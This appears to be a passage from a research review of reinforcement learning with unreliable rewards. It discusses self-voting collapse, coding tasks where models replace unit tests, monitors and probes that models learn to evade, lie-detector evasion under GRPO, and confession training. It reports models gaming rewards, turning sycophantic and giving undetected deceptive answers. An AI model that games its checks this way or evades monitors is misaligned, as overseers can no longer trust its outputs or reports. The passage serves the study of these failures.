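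The five rewards failed in different ways. Accuracy declined slowly with majority voting and self-certainty. The probability reward made answers too short, because it is the product of the token probabilities and every extra token lowers it. If each token has a probability of 95%, an answer of 10 tokens scores 0.60 and one of 50 tokens scores 0.08. The two entropy rewards are averages, so a model can raise them by adding text that is easy to predict. An answer of 10 tokens with a probability of 80% each has a trajectory-level reward of −0.22. If the model then repeats a phrase for another 90 tokens at 99% each, the reward rises to −0.03. Models trained on the entropy rewards filled their answers with repetition.

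The starting model strongly affects how soon collapse comes. He et al. tracked reward accuracy, the share of rewards that match those the correct answer would have produced. It fell to almost zero by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Accuracy stayed above 80% throughout for a version of the Qwen model already trained on a stronger model's reasoning.

He and colleagues propose a quick test of how much a model would gain from training on correct answers. The test trains the model with its own votes as the reward and records the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. Seven models reached that point after 14 to 195 steps, and those that lasted longer tended to gain more from correct answers. The test used less than a fifth of the tokens that full training did. Computing reward accuracy as He and colleagues define it requires correct answers, although they say the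 test needs none.

### Why small datasets avoid collapse

He and colleagues also trained for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Sets of 512 or more problems caused collapse, but sets of 32 and 128 did not. The results for 32 and 512 problems each held across three random seeds. They attribute the lack of collapse on small sets to the model overfitting to a few problems without changing much elsewhere. After training on 32 problems, the model's KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057, about half the value after training on 512.

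Unanimous answers may also contribute. With 32 problems, the model trains on every problem at every step, and its answers to each one soon agree, so further training changes little. A large dataset keeps supplying questions on which the answers still differ.

Training on the test questions is a safer use of voting. When He et al. trained a model on 40 problems from the AMC 2023 competition, accuracy improved on those problems and on the harder AIME 2024, without a collapse.

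### When the reward is the model's own verdict

Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics with its own verdicts as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as fast as when the reward was based on correct answers. When they continued training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write formulaic solutions that it would judge correct. Some repeated the final answer many times, and others contained phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

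Dash and colleagues got a worse result when they trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions such as length limits and required keywords. They used the self-judging set-up from the theory section without its safeguards. In 400 steps, the model's score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check.

In separate runs of 200 steps, a verifier with fixed weights supplied the reward. The score stayed at 73.8% when the verifier was a copy of the starting model, and rose to 82.4% when it was GPT-OSS-20B, a larger model from OpenAI. Fixing the weights therefore removed the incentive for leniency, but the model improved only with the better verifier.

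A model's own verdicts are more useful when checking is much easier than solving. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to over 80% with its own verdicts as the reward. For base models, reward accuracy dropped around step 200, when the policy began to exploit the verdicts, and then recovered. The 1.7B base model learned with only one of two wordings of the verification prompt. He et al. class this reward as external because arithmetic determines whether a solution is right. But the model still does the arithmetic, so its mistakes can make the reward wrong.

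### Which models and subjects benefit

Most of these experiments used Qwen models and mathematics. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models in mathematics, science and graph puzzles, with 1,024 training problems. Rewarding agreement with the majority vote produced lasting gains only in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training on mathematical text, and only in mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved in science at first but collapsed after 500 steps, when its answers converged on a single output.

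Rahman and colleagues found that self-certainty led to collapse in every setting, although He and colleagues had found it one of the slowest rewards to fail. He and colleagues trained for a single pass through a large dataset, whereas Rahman and colleagues trained for many passes through a much smaller one.

Rahman and colleagues also directly tested how much harm wrong votes do. For some training problems, they replaced the correct answer with the model's most common wrong answer. In mathematics and science, Qwen models still improved when up to 70% of the labels were wrong. The Llama models, and Qwen on graph puzzles, did worse once half or more were wrong. In mathematics, Llama learned the wrong labels about as quickly as the right ones.

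The difference probably comes from the models' earlier training rather than their design. Llama's correct answers to mathematics problems often came with reasoning that didn't support them, according to a language model that judged the solutions. Rahman and colleagues therefore trained Llama-3.2-3B-Base on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on 43,500 worked solutions with full reasoning. Majority voting then improved its accuracy. When the fine-tuning examples contained only the final solutions, voting didn't help, even with the extra mathematical text.

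### Why wrong votes can cancel out

The bridge example considers one question alone, but each update combines many. Wilson and colleagues calculate that, in a batch of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient (the direction in which it pushes the weights) accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that question, and the other questions cause the rest. One wrong vote therefore has little effect by itself, but many can have a larger effect if they push the weights in the same direction.

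Suppose 64 wrong votes each push the weights by one unit. If the directions are unrelated, most of the movement cancels out and the total is about √64, or 8 units. If the directions are the same, the total is 64 units. The gradients from correct answers share a direction, so in a large batch their total grows almost in proportion to the number of questions. If the batch is large enough, unrelated errors become negligible by comparison, even if they are common.

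To test this, Wilson and colleagues used the same sampled answers to calculate the updates that votes and correct answers would produce. They estimated the cosine between the directions of the two updates, correcting for the random choice of questions. A cosine of 1 means that the directions are the same, though sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1. The estimates for five Qwen and Llama models were between 1.00 and 1.01. The table shows how the structure of the errors mattered for one of these models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

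| Reward | Answers with the wrong reward | Cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct answers, 20% of rewards flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct answers, 20% flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct answers, 30% flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Self-certainty | – | 0.90 |

Flipping rewards by length takes the reward from the longest right answers and gives it to the shortest wrong ones. This error favours shorter answers on every question, so it doesn't cancel out. At a 30% flip rate, it turns the update slightly away from the correct direction.

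Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each reward and tested it on MATH-500, 500 competition problems they had not used for training. The starting model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems. After training on votes, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. The sharpening theorem can't explain this improvement because it treats each question separately.

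Rewarding correct answers still worked better than rewarding agreement with the majority vote. The accuracy of single answers rose by 23.7 percentage points with votes and 26.2 with correct answers, but the accuracy of the majority among 64 answers rose by only 2.6 points with votes, compared with 9.9 with correct answers. The model trained on votes mostly learned to give its majority answer more often. The comparison of gradients also leaves out questions on which the sampled answers were all right or all wrong, which made up 92 of 256 for the main model. When all the answers are wrong, a reward for correct answers has no effect, but voting can still reinforce the most common error.

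He et al. found that rewarding a model for matching its own majority answer can improve accuracy even when that answer is wrong. They trained a model this way on 32 problems, selected because the majority of 64 answers was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was correct, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved.

They also trained on six single problems whose highest-reward answer was mostly wrong, and two other problems changed from wrong to right. But these were the two that had improved in the 25-problem experiment. The model's confidence already tended to favour the right answer on them, so any sharpening may have been enough to correct them.

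### What could reconcile the two sides

Differences in training length may explain much of the disagreement. Wilson and colleagues trained for 20 steps, whereas the most stable runs by He and colleagues collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Errors that nearly cancel within one batch can still add up over many batches. Wilson and colleagues found that errors accumulated slightly faster over nine successive steps than unrelated errors would.

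Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, provide evidence that wrong votes cause the eventual collapse. They trained three Qwen3 models using the models' own votes as the reward, then repeated the training without the questions on which the vote was wrong. The original runs collapsed, but the repeated runs stayed stable. Before each collapse, the votes became steadily less accurate, so the model was learning from more and more errors.

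The model's accuracy before training also matters. Majority voting gave the wrong reward to only 7.5% of the answers in the table above, and those errors had little in common. A less accurate model may make the same mistake on many questions. If it counts both end dates whenever it calculates a duration, its wrong votes on such questions all reward the same faulty method, and a larger batch won't cancel them out.

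The effect of model family is harder to separate from the other factors. Wilson and colleagues trained only a Qwen model, and they acknowledge that Qwen models can improve even from rewards unrelated to correctness. Their gradient comparison included Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had a cosine similarity of 1.00, but Rahman and colleagues found that voting didn't help that model in mathematics. Closely matched gradients at the start of training therefore don't guarantee that the model will improve.

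The same Llama model did improve in shorter runs. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that voting raised the model's average on three benchmarks from 23.1% to 35.4% when it trained on the benchmark questions. Nobody has yet tested this account directly by tracking how the errors coincide, up to a collapse, in models with different prior accuracy.

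### Repairs that add little evidence

Some fixes try to prevent collapse without checking which answers are right. Hwang and Hwang gave a bonus for rare answers while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with TTRL on MATH-500. The bonus kept the model from settling on one answer and raised the chance that at least one of 32 answers was right. But it lowered the accuracy of single answers, because it preserves wrong alternatives as well as right ones.

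Rentschler and Roberts added three fixed models from other developers as evaluators and averaged their verdicts with those of the model in training. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed, because the evaluators shared too many weaknesses and the model in training found patterns that most of them accepted.

Dash and colleagues also tested their guard against always-yes collapse. The guard includes the penalty and the labelled verdicts mentioned in the theory section. The model also judges each checklist item several times, and in some runs it trains on its own recent answers where these repeated verdicts were clear enough.

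| Version of the guard | IFEval after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.89 |
| Known labels, three verdicts per item | 74.77 |
| The same with a weaker penalty | 75.56 |
| Recent answers added | 76.27 |
| Recent answers and eight verdicts per item | 77.02 |

Only the known labels come from outside the model. The full guard added 3.1 points, while an outside verifier, GPT-OSS-20B, added 8.5 in 200 steps. Differences of less than a point on 541 prompts are too small to show which parts of the guard matter. The guarded runs lasted only 100 steps, whereas the score of 55.1% without a guard came after 400. The guarded runs therefore show that a model can improve with the guard, but not that the guard prevents collapse in a longer run.

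### Correct answers for a few questions

Giving the evaluator a small share of the correct answers had a much larger effect on the model that Rentschler and Roberts trained. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the extended run when the evaluator had the correct answers to 10% of the questions, and declined only slightly when it had 1%.

The form of the reward may explain why so few questions with known answers were enough. The reward is the logarithm of the evaluator's "Yes" probability, and this method doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation. Suppose the policy has learned to persuade the evaluator, so that two solutions get "Yes" probabilities of 99% and 95%. Their rewards differ by 0.04. If the evaluator sees the correct answer, a right solution might get 99% and a wrong one 1%, so their rewards would differ by 4.6. One question with a known answer could then influence the update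 as much as a hundred others. The experiment used one model and easy mathematics, so known answers for 1% of questions may not be enough elsewhere.

### Tool checks on votes

Liao and colleagues check each solution with code before counting its vote. A language model turns the solution into Python, an interpreter runs the code, and the solution counts as verified if the result matches its final answer. Verified solutions get ω votes each, and the others get one. In the bridge example, if only the three solutions with the answer 103 pass and ω is 2, 103 wins by six votes to four.

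The interpreter calculates reliably but doesn't check whether the code represents the question correctly, so a model that counts both end dates in its code will verify 104. The table gives average accuracy (%) on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500 after training on each benchmark's questions.

| Model | Before training | Votes | Tool-checked votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.8 | 31.8 | 33.3 |
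| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.0 | 45.9 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.0 | 65.5 | 67.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 3.1 | 21.5 | 23.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.1 | 35.4 | 38.2 |

Tool checks added 1.5 to 2.9 points for every model, much less than voting had already added. Part of the gain from voting may come from learning to present answers in the expected format. Qwen3-4B solved none of the AIME problems before training and 36.4% after training on votes, and He et al. cite research that attributes early gains to learning the output format.

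### Buying labels where the votes are unreliable

Wang and colleagues pay for correct answers only where they expect them to matter. Their method, CARE, makes these decisions during training:

1. A small classifier estimates whether each vote is right, using the model's internal activations, the lengths of the answers and how far they agree. The most reliable votes serve as labels.
2. For the other questions, a second classifier estimates how much a correct label would change the advantages.
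3. The method buys correct answers for the questions with the largest expected change, up to 20% of all questions.
4. It leaves out the remaining questions.

The change in the second step is the distance between two lists of advantages, one based on the vote and one on the correct answer. For the first group in the bridge example, it is 5.3, close to the maximum of 5.7 for eight answers. If none of the eight answers had been 103, it would be 2.8, because GRPO reinforces no answer when all of them are wrong. A correct label is therefore most useful when the model sometimes finds the right answer but the majority vote is wrong.

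The table gives average accuracy (%) on six mathematics benchmarks for three Qwen3 base models.

| Model size | Before training | Votes only | Votes and random labels for 20% | CARE with labels for 20% | Labels for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| 4B | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| 8B | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

Adding correct labels for a random fifth of the questions made almost no difference, because wrong votes on the other questions still caused collapse. Training on that fifth alone worked better than combining the labels with votes. Much of CARE's advantage therefore comes from discarding doubtful votes. In its best setting for the 4B model, CARE trained on votes for 25% of the questions and correct answers for 20%, and left out the other 55%.

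## Experiments that train against a monitor or a probe

Most of the rewards in the previous sections are for things developers want, such as supported claims or correct answers. Another approach keeps a flawed reward and adds a detector that takes reward away when the model games it. The detector may be a language model that judges the answers, or a probe, which is a small classifier that detects a property such as deception from a model's internal activations. Labelled collections such as TRACE can't show how well a detector keeps working during training, so researchers have to test it in a training run.

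### A coding task in which the model can replace the tests

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on 992 programming problems with a loophole. The prompt included the name of the function that would test the code, and if the model defined a function with that name, its version replaced the real tests. The prompt didn't suggest doing this. An answer earned 0.5 if the code compiled and another 3 if it passed whichever tests ran, so a genuine solution earned as much as one that replaced the tests.

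Wong and colleagues count an answer as gamed if it passes the model's own test but fails the real ones. Such an answer is also a self-validating claim, since the model wrote the test. A correct solution that also replaces the tests doesn't count as gamed. They classify a run as gamed if gamed answers outnumber correct ones, or if fewer than about 6% of answers (half the original model's rate) are correct.

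All ten runs without a detector were gamed. Wong and colleagues then tried two detectors:

- Judge: Qwen3 235B, a much larger model, scored each answer for suspicion. Its instructions described reward gaming in general but not this loophole.
- Probe: a classifier trained on examples of deception and sycophancy from other datasets read the activations of the model in training.

A flagged answer lost 3 points, as much as it could earn by passing the tests. Models still gamed the tests in most runs. Wong and colleagues measured real performance by closing the loophole and running the true tests. Models trained with the judge did slightly better than the original model, and models trained with the probe did slightly worse. Both did far worse than models trained on the same problems without the loophole.

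### Systematic errors and random errors

Before training, the judge had classified 86% of test examples correctly. To find out whether accuracy was the problem, Wong and colleagues built artificial detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. The versions with 90% and 70% accuracy did at least as well as the real detectors at preventing gaming and improving real performance. A real detector's errors follow patterns that the policy can learn to exploit, whereas random errors have no pattern to learn.

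The expected rewards give a rough idea of how accurate a detector with random errors must be. Let a be its accuracy and p the share of honest attempts that solve the problem. If all code compiles and every gamed answer passes its own test, the average rewards are

gaming: 3.5 − 3a

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3p − 3(1 − a),

so honest attempts pay better when a > 1 − p/2. Wong and colleagues put p at about 35% around the time gaming takes over, which makes the threshold 82.5%. At 90% accuracy, gaming earns 0.8 and an honest attempt 1.25. At 70%, gaming earns 1.4 and an honest attempt only 0.65. The 70% detector therefore did better against the real ones than this calculation would suggest, and the calculation can't fully explain its results.

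Before training, GLM 5.1 classified 85% of the test examples correctly as a judge, about as many as Qwen3 235B. But models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse, so it isn't a reliable fix.

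### Penalising flagged answers or dropping them

A penalty lowers the reward of a flagged answer. Screening instead removes the answer from the GRPO group, so it doesn't affect the advantages or directly contribute to the reward part of the update. The invented group below has one correct answer, three honest failures and two gamed answers, and the detector flags one of the gamed answers.

| Answer | Advantage without a detector | With a penalty of 3 | With screening |
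|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.00 | +1.41 | +1.22 |
| Each honest failure | −1.00 | −0.71 | −0.82 |
| Gamed and flagged | +1.00 | −0.71 | – |
| Gamed and missed | +1.00 | +1.41 | +1.22 |

With either a penalty or screening, training reinforces a gaming answer that the detector misses as strongly as a correct one. The penalty also creates a contrast between flagged and missed answers, which gives the policy information about the detector. Screening removes that contrast but does less to discourage gaming.

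Wong and colleagues measured the strength of this signal as the average penalty divided by the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps. They varied it by changing the size of the penalty, the threshold for flagging an answer, and whether the penalty grew with the detector's score. Signal strength had a correlation of −0.65 with gaming. Small penalties didn't prevent gaming at all, which is unsurprising because a flagged answer that loses 1.5 points still earns 2.0, while an honest failure earns 0.5.

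Stronger signals also led to more of what Wong and colleagues call representation drift, in which training changes the model's internals in a way that lowers the probe's scores. They measured drift by comparing the probe's scores on the trained model's activations with its scores on the original model's activations. In 40% of runs with the largest penalty, which was scaled to the probe's score, the model degenerated until it gave only incorrect answers. Screening prevented drift completely, but some of those runs still led to gaming because the probe missed gamed answers for other reasons. Screening had no benefit with a judge.

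A probe trained on this loophole worked much better. Wong and colleagues trained it on answers from three of the unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs with the probe in place. The model gamed none of them, and the probe's readings didn't drift. In seven new runs the probe also suppressed gaming, but its readings drifted about as much as the original probe's. A developer who looked only at the rate of gaming would not have noticed that the probe was becoming less reliable. Training such a probe requires examples of the loophole in use, and a developer who has those can often close the loophole instead.

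### Easier problems and the order of training

The threshold 1 − p/2 also suggests that easier problems should help, because a model that can solve them has less to gain from gaming. When p rises from 20% to 49%, the accuracy that a detector needs falls from 90% to about 76%. Wong and colleagues compared training sets with these two starting success rates. Even without a detector, the model gamed the reward in only 60% of runs on the easy set, compared with 100% on the hard one, and gaming began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the easy-set runs hardly changed the results, so the easier problems did more than postpone gaming.

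In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to delay gaming without using a detector in the reward. They recorded 325 training runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on similar programming tasks. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are gamed. A model that gamed more often before training did not always reach onset sooner. Onset also depended on the order of the problems, the number of answers per problem and the learning rate, and it varied between repeated runs with the same settings.

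The simulator tracks the probability that the model answers each problem correctly, games it or does neither, and learns from past runs how one training step changes these probabilities. After learning from ten runs of the small model, it predicted the median onset of gaming for new settings of the larger model with an average error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates based on five actual runs with those settings. Using the simulator to choose the order of problems let the model train for 96.6% longer before gaming began.

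This approach gives the policy no detector to train against, but it delays gaming and does not prevent it. The simulator also needs earlier runs on the same problems, and someone must already be able to detect the gaming in those runs. Deng and colleagues also found that an easy-to-hard order made gaming worse. This complicates the advice from Wong and colleagues, who tested only easier sets of problems but suggest either those or curriculum learning, which usually means going from easy problems to hard ones.

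### Sycophantic medical advice and invented biographies

Wong and colleagues applied what they had learned to two other tasks. They lowered the detector's threshold to catch more gaming, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used either a more capable judge or a probe with screening.

In the medical task, a patient's question ends with a suggested diagnosis that is wrong half the time. The model receives a reward of 1 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a wrong suggestion. It became sycophantic even though the correct answer earned twice the reward. The improved judge reduced gaming by 23.2 percentage points without reducing performance, while the improved probe reduced gaming by 22.4 points and performance by 1.2. Both brought gaming down to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe did this despite being quite inaccurate.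 In earlier tests at the same threshold, it caught 75% of gamed answers but also flagged 48% of the others.

The biography task is closer to the factuality rewards discussed earlier. The reward adds scores for detail (the number of claims, up to 15), correctness (the share of claims that a Wikipedia extract supports) and writing quality, and deducts points for very simple prose. The loophole is just that the reward counts detail twice.

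| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Detail counted once | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Detail counted twice | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| The same with the first judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| The same with the improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| The same with the improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

When the reward counted detail twice, the model filled its biographies with specific claims, and about nine in ten of them lacked support. The improved judge lowered the share of gamed biographies by 86.2 points, while the improved probe lowered it by only 9. But correctness reached only 0.32 with the improved judge, compared with 0.49 when the reward counted detail once. For this task, correcting the reward would therefore have worked better than adding any of the detectors.

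Wong and colleagues recommend choosing judges for how robust they are in training rather than for accuracy alone, and accepting more false alarms to catch more gaming. For probes, they recommend screening and, where practical, training on examples from the task itself. They also say that no method fully removed gaming without some loss of performance, and that detectors can't replace careful task design. Their evidence comes from one small model that answered without reasoning first, on tasks where a program could identify the gaming.

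### Paying a model to retract or correct doubtful claims

A probe can also provide a positive reward. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, use probes to train Gemma 3 12B to repair its own unsupported claims, a method they call reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). To prepare the probes, they had the model write long answers to about 21,000 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked about 5 million claims from these answers with a web search and found 23% of them unsupported. It also graded the model's attempts to repair unsupported claims. Four probes learned to predict Gemini's labels from Gemma's activations. Training then works as follows:

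1. The model writes a long answer to a question.
2. One probe marks the checkable claims, and another estimates the probability that each is unsupported. Claims that score at least 0.7 go to the next step.
3. In a separate conversation, the model sees a doubtful claim and writes several short replies. Each reply maintains the claim, retracts it or corrects it.
4. The original model acts as a judge. An unreadable reply gets −0.2, and a vague one gets 0.
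5. For the remaining corrections and retractions, a probe estimates the probability that the reply resolves the error. This estimate determines the reward.
6. Reinforcement learning makes the better replies to each claim more likely.

If the bridge answer's claim about the town library were wrong, the model could correct it by naming the real builder or retract it by saying that it isn't sure who built the library. Retractions are easier, so they receive a smaller reward. If q is the probe's estimate for a retraction, the reward is 0.65 × (q − λ), with limits on very high and very low values. The program raises λ whenever more than 40% of the replies are retractions. With λ = 0, a retraction with an estimate of 0.8 receives 0.52, so a correction receives more if its estimate is above 0.52. The published rules give a positive reward only for corrections and retractions, so a model that rightly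 defends a true claim gets no reward for it.

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model produced, but most of this reduction depends on running the probes while the model answers a user:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer unsupported claims by itself | 10 |
| The model makes fewer later errors after a repair appears in its answer | 35 |
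| The repairs resolve errors, after subtracting any new ones | 13 |

The system also writes 32 candidate repairs for each doubtful claim and uses the reward probes to choose one. When the repairs are not put into the answer, the total reduction is 31%. The untrained model achieves about the same reduction when the probes run and its repairs are put into the answer, so training accounts for only part of the 58%. The probes caught 56% of the unsupported claims that the trained model still made. Of every 100 such claims, the system corrected about 12, retracted 20, mishandled 24 and missed 44.

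The model made about as many claims per answer after training as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), so its own 10-point reduction did not come from writing less. Its answers won 50.9% of comparisons judged by Gemini. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a two-point fall on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Computing the rewards for 300 steps cost about $3,800, and Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Gemini grade every reply would have cost about $344,000.

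They took three precautions to keep the probes valid during training:

- The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the reply. Changes to the trained model's internals therefore can't affect the reward unless they change the text.
- The judge's checks withhold the reward from text that is unreadable, vague or off topic.
- A KL penalty limits how far the model can drift, though only loosely, because the program replaces the reference model with the current one every 192 steps.

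After training, Prasad and colleagues used the reward probes to choose repairs, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's. The repairs succeeded about equally often, which suggests that the probes still worked. But this was a single run, and Gemini both supplied the probes' training labels and graded the final answers, so it was not a held-out judge. Prasad and colleagues also acknowledge that a longer run might teach the model to exploit the probes.

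### When training leads to honesty and when it leads to undetected lies

The main risk of all these methods is that the model may learn to game the reward in ways the detector misses, instead of learning to stop. The reward rises in either case, so the training curve doesn't show which has happened. Wong and colleagues cite 2025 work by Baker and colleagues in which penalising signs of gaming in a model's written reasoning could leave the gaming in place and teach the model to hide it.

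Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested which training conditions make a model honest and which teach it to evade a lie detector. Each of their 65,000 examples has background information, a question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the background. They trained a probe on 5% of the examples to serve as the lie detector. Simulated labellers then chose between the two answers to each question, valuing an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1. The detector affected only these labels, which Cundy and Gleave used to train models with GRPO or DPO.

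| Training method | Lies that the detector catches | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly to more than 85% of the trained model's answers once the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies. Average rewards would predict a much lower threshold. If a detector catches lies at random with probability t, a lie earns 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t on average, which is less than the truth's reward of 1 whenever t is above one-third. At 57%, the average lie earns only 0.29. The GRPO models must therefore have concentrated on lies that the detector missed, exploiting the same weakness that made real detectors worse than random ones in the coding task.

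DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so the model gets no feedback on which of its own lies would score well. The rate of deception under DPO rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. GRPO needs a reward model to score new answers, and a more accurate reward model generally led to more deception, presumably because it reproduced the detector's blind spots more closely.

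The KL penalty coefficient, β, mattered much more when the detector caught about 70% of lies than when it caught about 90%. With the weaker detector, GRPO models trained with β below 0.05 gave undetected deceptive answers about 90% of the time, and deception fell towards zero as β increased. Wong and colleagues used β = 0.001 and Prasad and colleagues used 0.02. Both are lower than the values that kept these models honest, although the effect of β also depends on the size of the rewards. A strong penalty helps only if the reference model is honest.

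Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, methods like DPO that involve little exploration, and a strong KL penalty. Their results come from one synthetic dataset and models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained for honesty, so the exact thresholds may not apply elsewhere. They also recommend checking the trained model with a held-out detector, but this would have been only partly effective in the coding experiment. On three runs trained against Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%.

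## Experiments that reward models for reporting their own failures

The monitors and probes in the previous section have to find misconduct without the model's help, and a model can learn to misbehave in ways they miss. A developer could instead train the model to report its own failures. Models can often recognise these failures. GPT-4, for example, recognised most of its false claims when they came up in a new session. But a report is also a claim by the model about its own work, so training has to reward reports for being accurate, not just reassuring.

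### A second output with its own reward

The best-known method of this kind is the confession, which OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes. OpenAI tried it on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. Training works as follows:

1. The model answers the user, and the usual reward scores the answer for correctness, style, safety and so on.
2. A system message asks the model for a report on that answer.
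3. The report lists every explicit or implicit instruction, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and lists any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate reward model, the judge, scores the report for the completeness of the list, the accuracy of the assessment and the coverage of uncertainties.
5. Training applies this score only to the report. Nothing in the report changes the reward for the answer.

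For the function that always returns 103, an honest report would list "count the days between any two dates" as a failed instruction and point out that the test covers only one pair of dates. The model would keep its reward for passing the test and earn a further reward for reporting accurately.

Confessions therefore give the model no reason to stop gaming the reward, and OpenAI presents them as a tool for monitoring and diagnosis, not prevention. Penalising the model for what it admits is risky. When *hacktrace* (2026) penalised code based on the model's self-reports, the model had stopped writing solutions by the end of some long runs.

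Even with separate rewards, training the reports could change the answers, because the same weights produce both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of added weights that is inactive while the model writes its answer.

### When an honest report pays

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect models to report honestly even when the judge is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the reward model that scores the answer. Gaming the reward model then has a higher expected reward than trying to solve the task. If a false report also fools the judge half the time, an honest report has the higher expected reward whenever the judge accepts honest admissions more than half the time.

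The table assumes that the judge accepts 90% of honest admissions and that each successful output earns 1.

| What the model does | Answer's reward | Report's reward | Total | Total if admitting cancelled the answer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games the task and denies it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Games the task and admits it | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

When a model's report and its answer are rewarded separately, the model gets more reward for admitting a failure than for denying it. If the model lost its reward for the answer by admitting the failure, it would do better to deny it, even with the same judge.

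If the judge accepts honest admissions with probability h and false reports with probability f, honesty earns more reward on average when h > f. Bottman and Oblomkov compared a checkable counterexample with a bluff in the same way. Barak and colleagues give two reasons to expect h to be larger than f. A model that cheated deliberately can easily show how it did so, and checking the fault named in a report is easier than searching the answer for every possible fault.

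The judge doesn't need to know in advance whether the answer broke a rule, so developers can add confessions to all their ordinary training tasks instead of building special ones where they know what the model did wrong.

### What the argument assumes about the judge

The relevant value of f is the acceptance rate for the kind of false report that the judge accepts most often, rather than the judge's average error rate, because a policy can exploit systematic errors, as it did with the detectors in the previous section. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of reports that include the sentence "I counted the words in each sentence", whether or not this is true. A false report with that sentence then earns more reward on average than an honest admission with a 90% chance of acceptance, even if the judge rejects most other false reports.

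Omission is a different risk because the judge has no false statement to check. If the judge would notice an omitted fault 1% of the time but misunderstand an honest explanation of it 5% of the time, a report that omits the fault succeeds 99% of the time and one that explains it succeeds 95% of the time. Barak and colleagues argue that the more egregious and deliberate the misconduct, the easier it is to prove. This is convincing for a function that returns a fixed number, but less so for misconduct that is hard to explain, such as subtly slanting a long analysis. In those cases, the judge may need nearly as much skill to follow the admission as to find the fault unaided.

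### A judge that couldn't count

OpenAI tested the argument by training a model with a weak judge. The tasks set a word count for each sentence. In one, the model had to write a letter from a famous chef, alternating between sentences of 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it by adding labels such as "(12)" to its sentences. In the published example, one sentence labeled "(12)" has 20 words.

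The same weak model also judged the confessions. As training went on, this judge became worse at noticing answers with the wrong word counts, but the model being trained admitted such failures more often, until it did so nearly 100% of the time. In its confession for the chef's letter, the model mentions the labels and concludes that the sentences don't have the required lengths.

This is good evidence on judge bias, because the judge's weakness was systematic and the model had already learned to exploit it in its answers. However, the result may depend on the task. A wrong word count is simple to admit, and even a judge that counts badly can check a single sentence once the report points to it. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the confession reward, since the experiment had no matching run without it. The model might have become better at recognising the trick just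 by using it more often.

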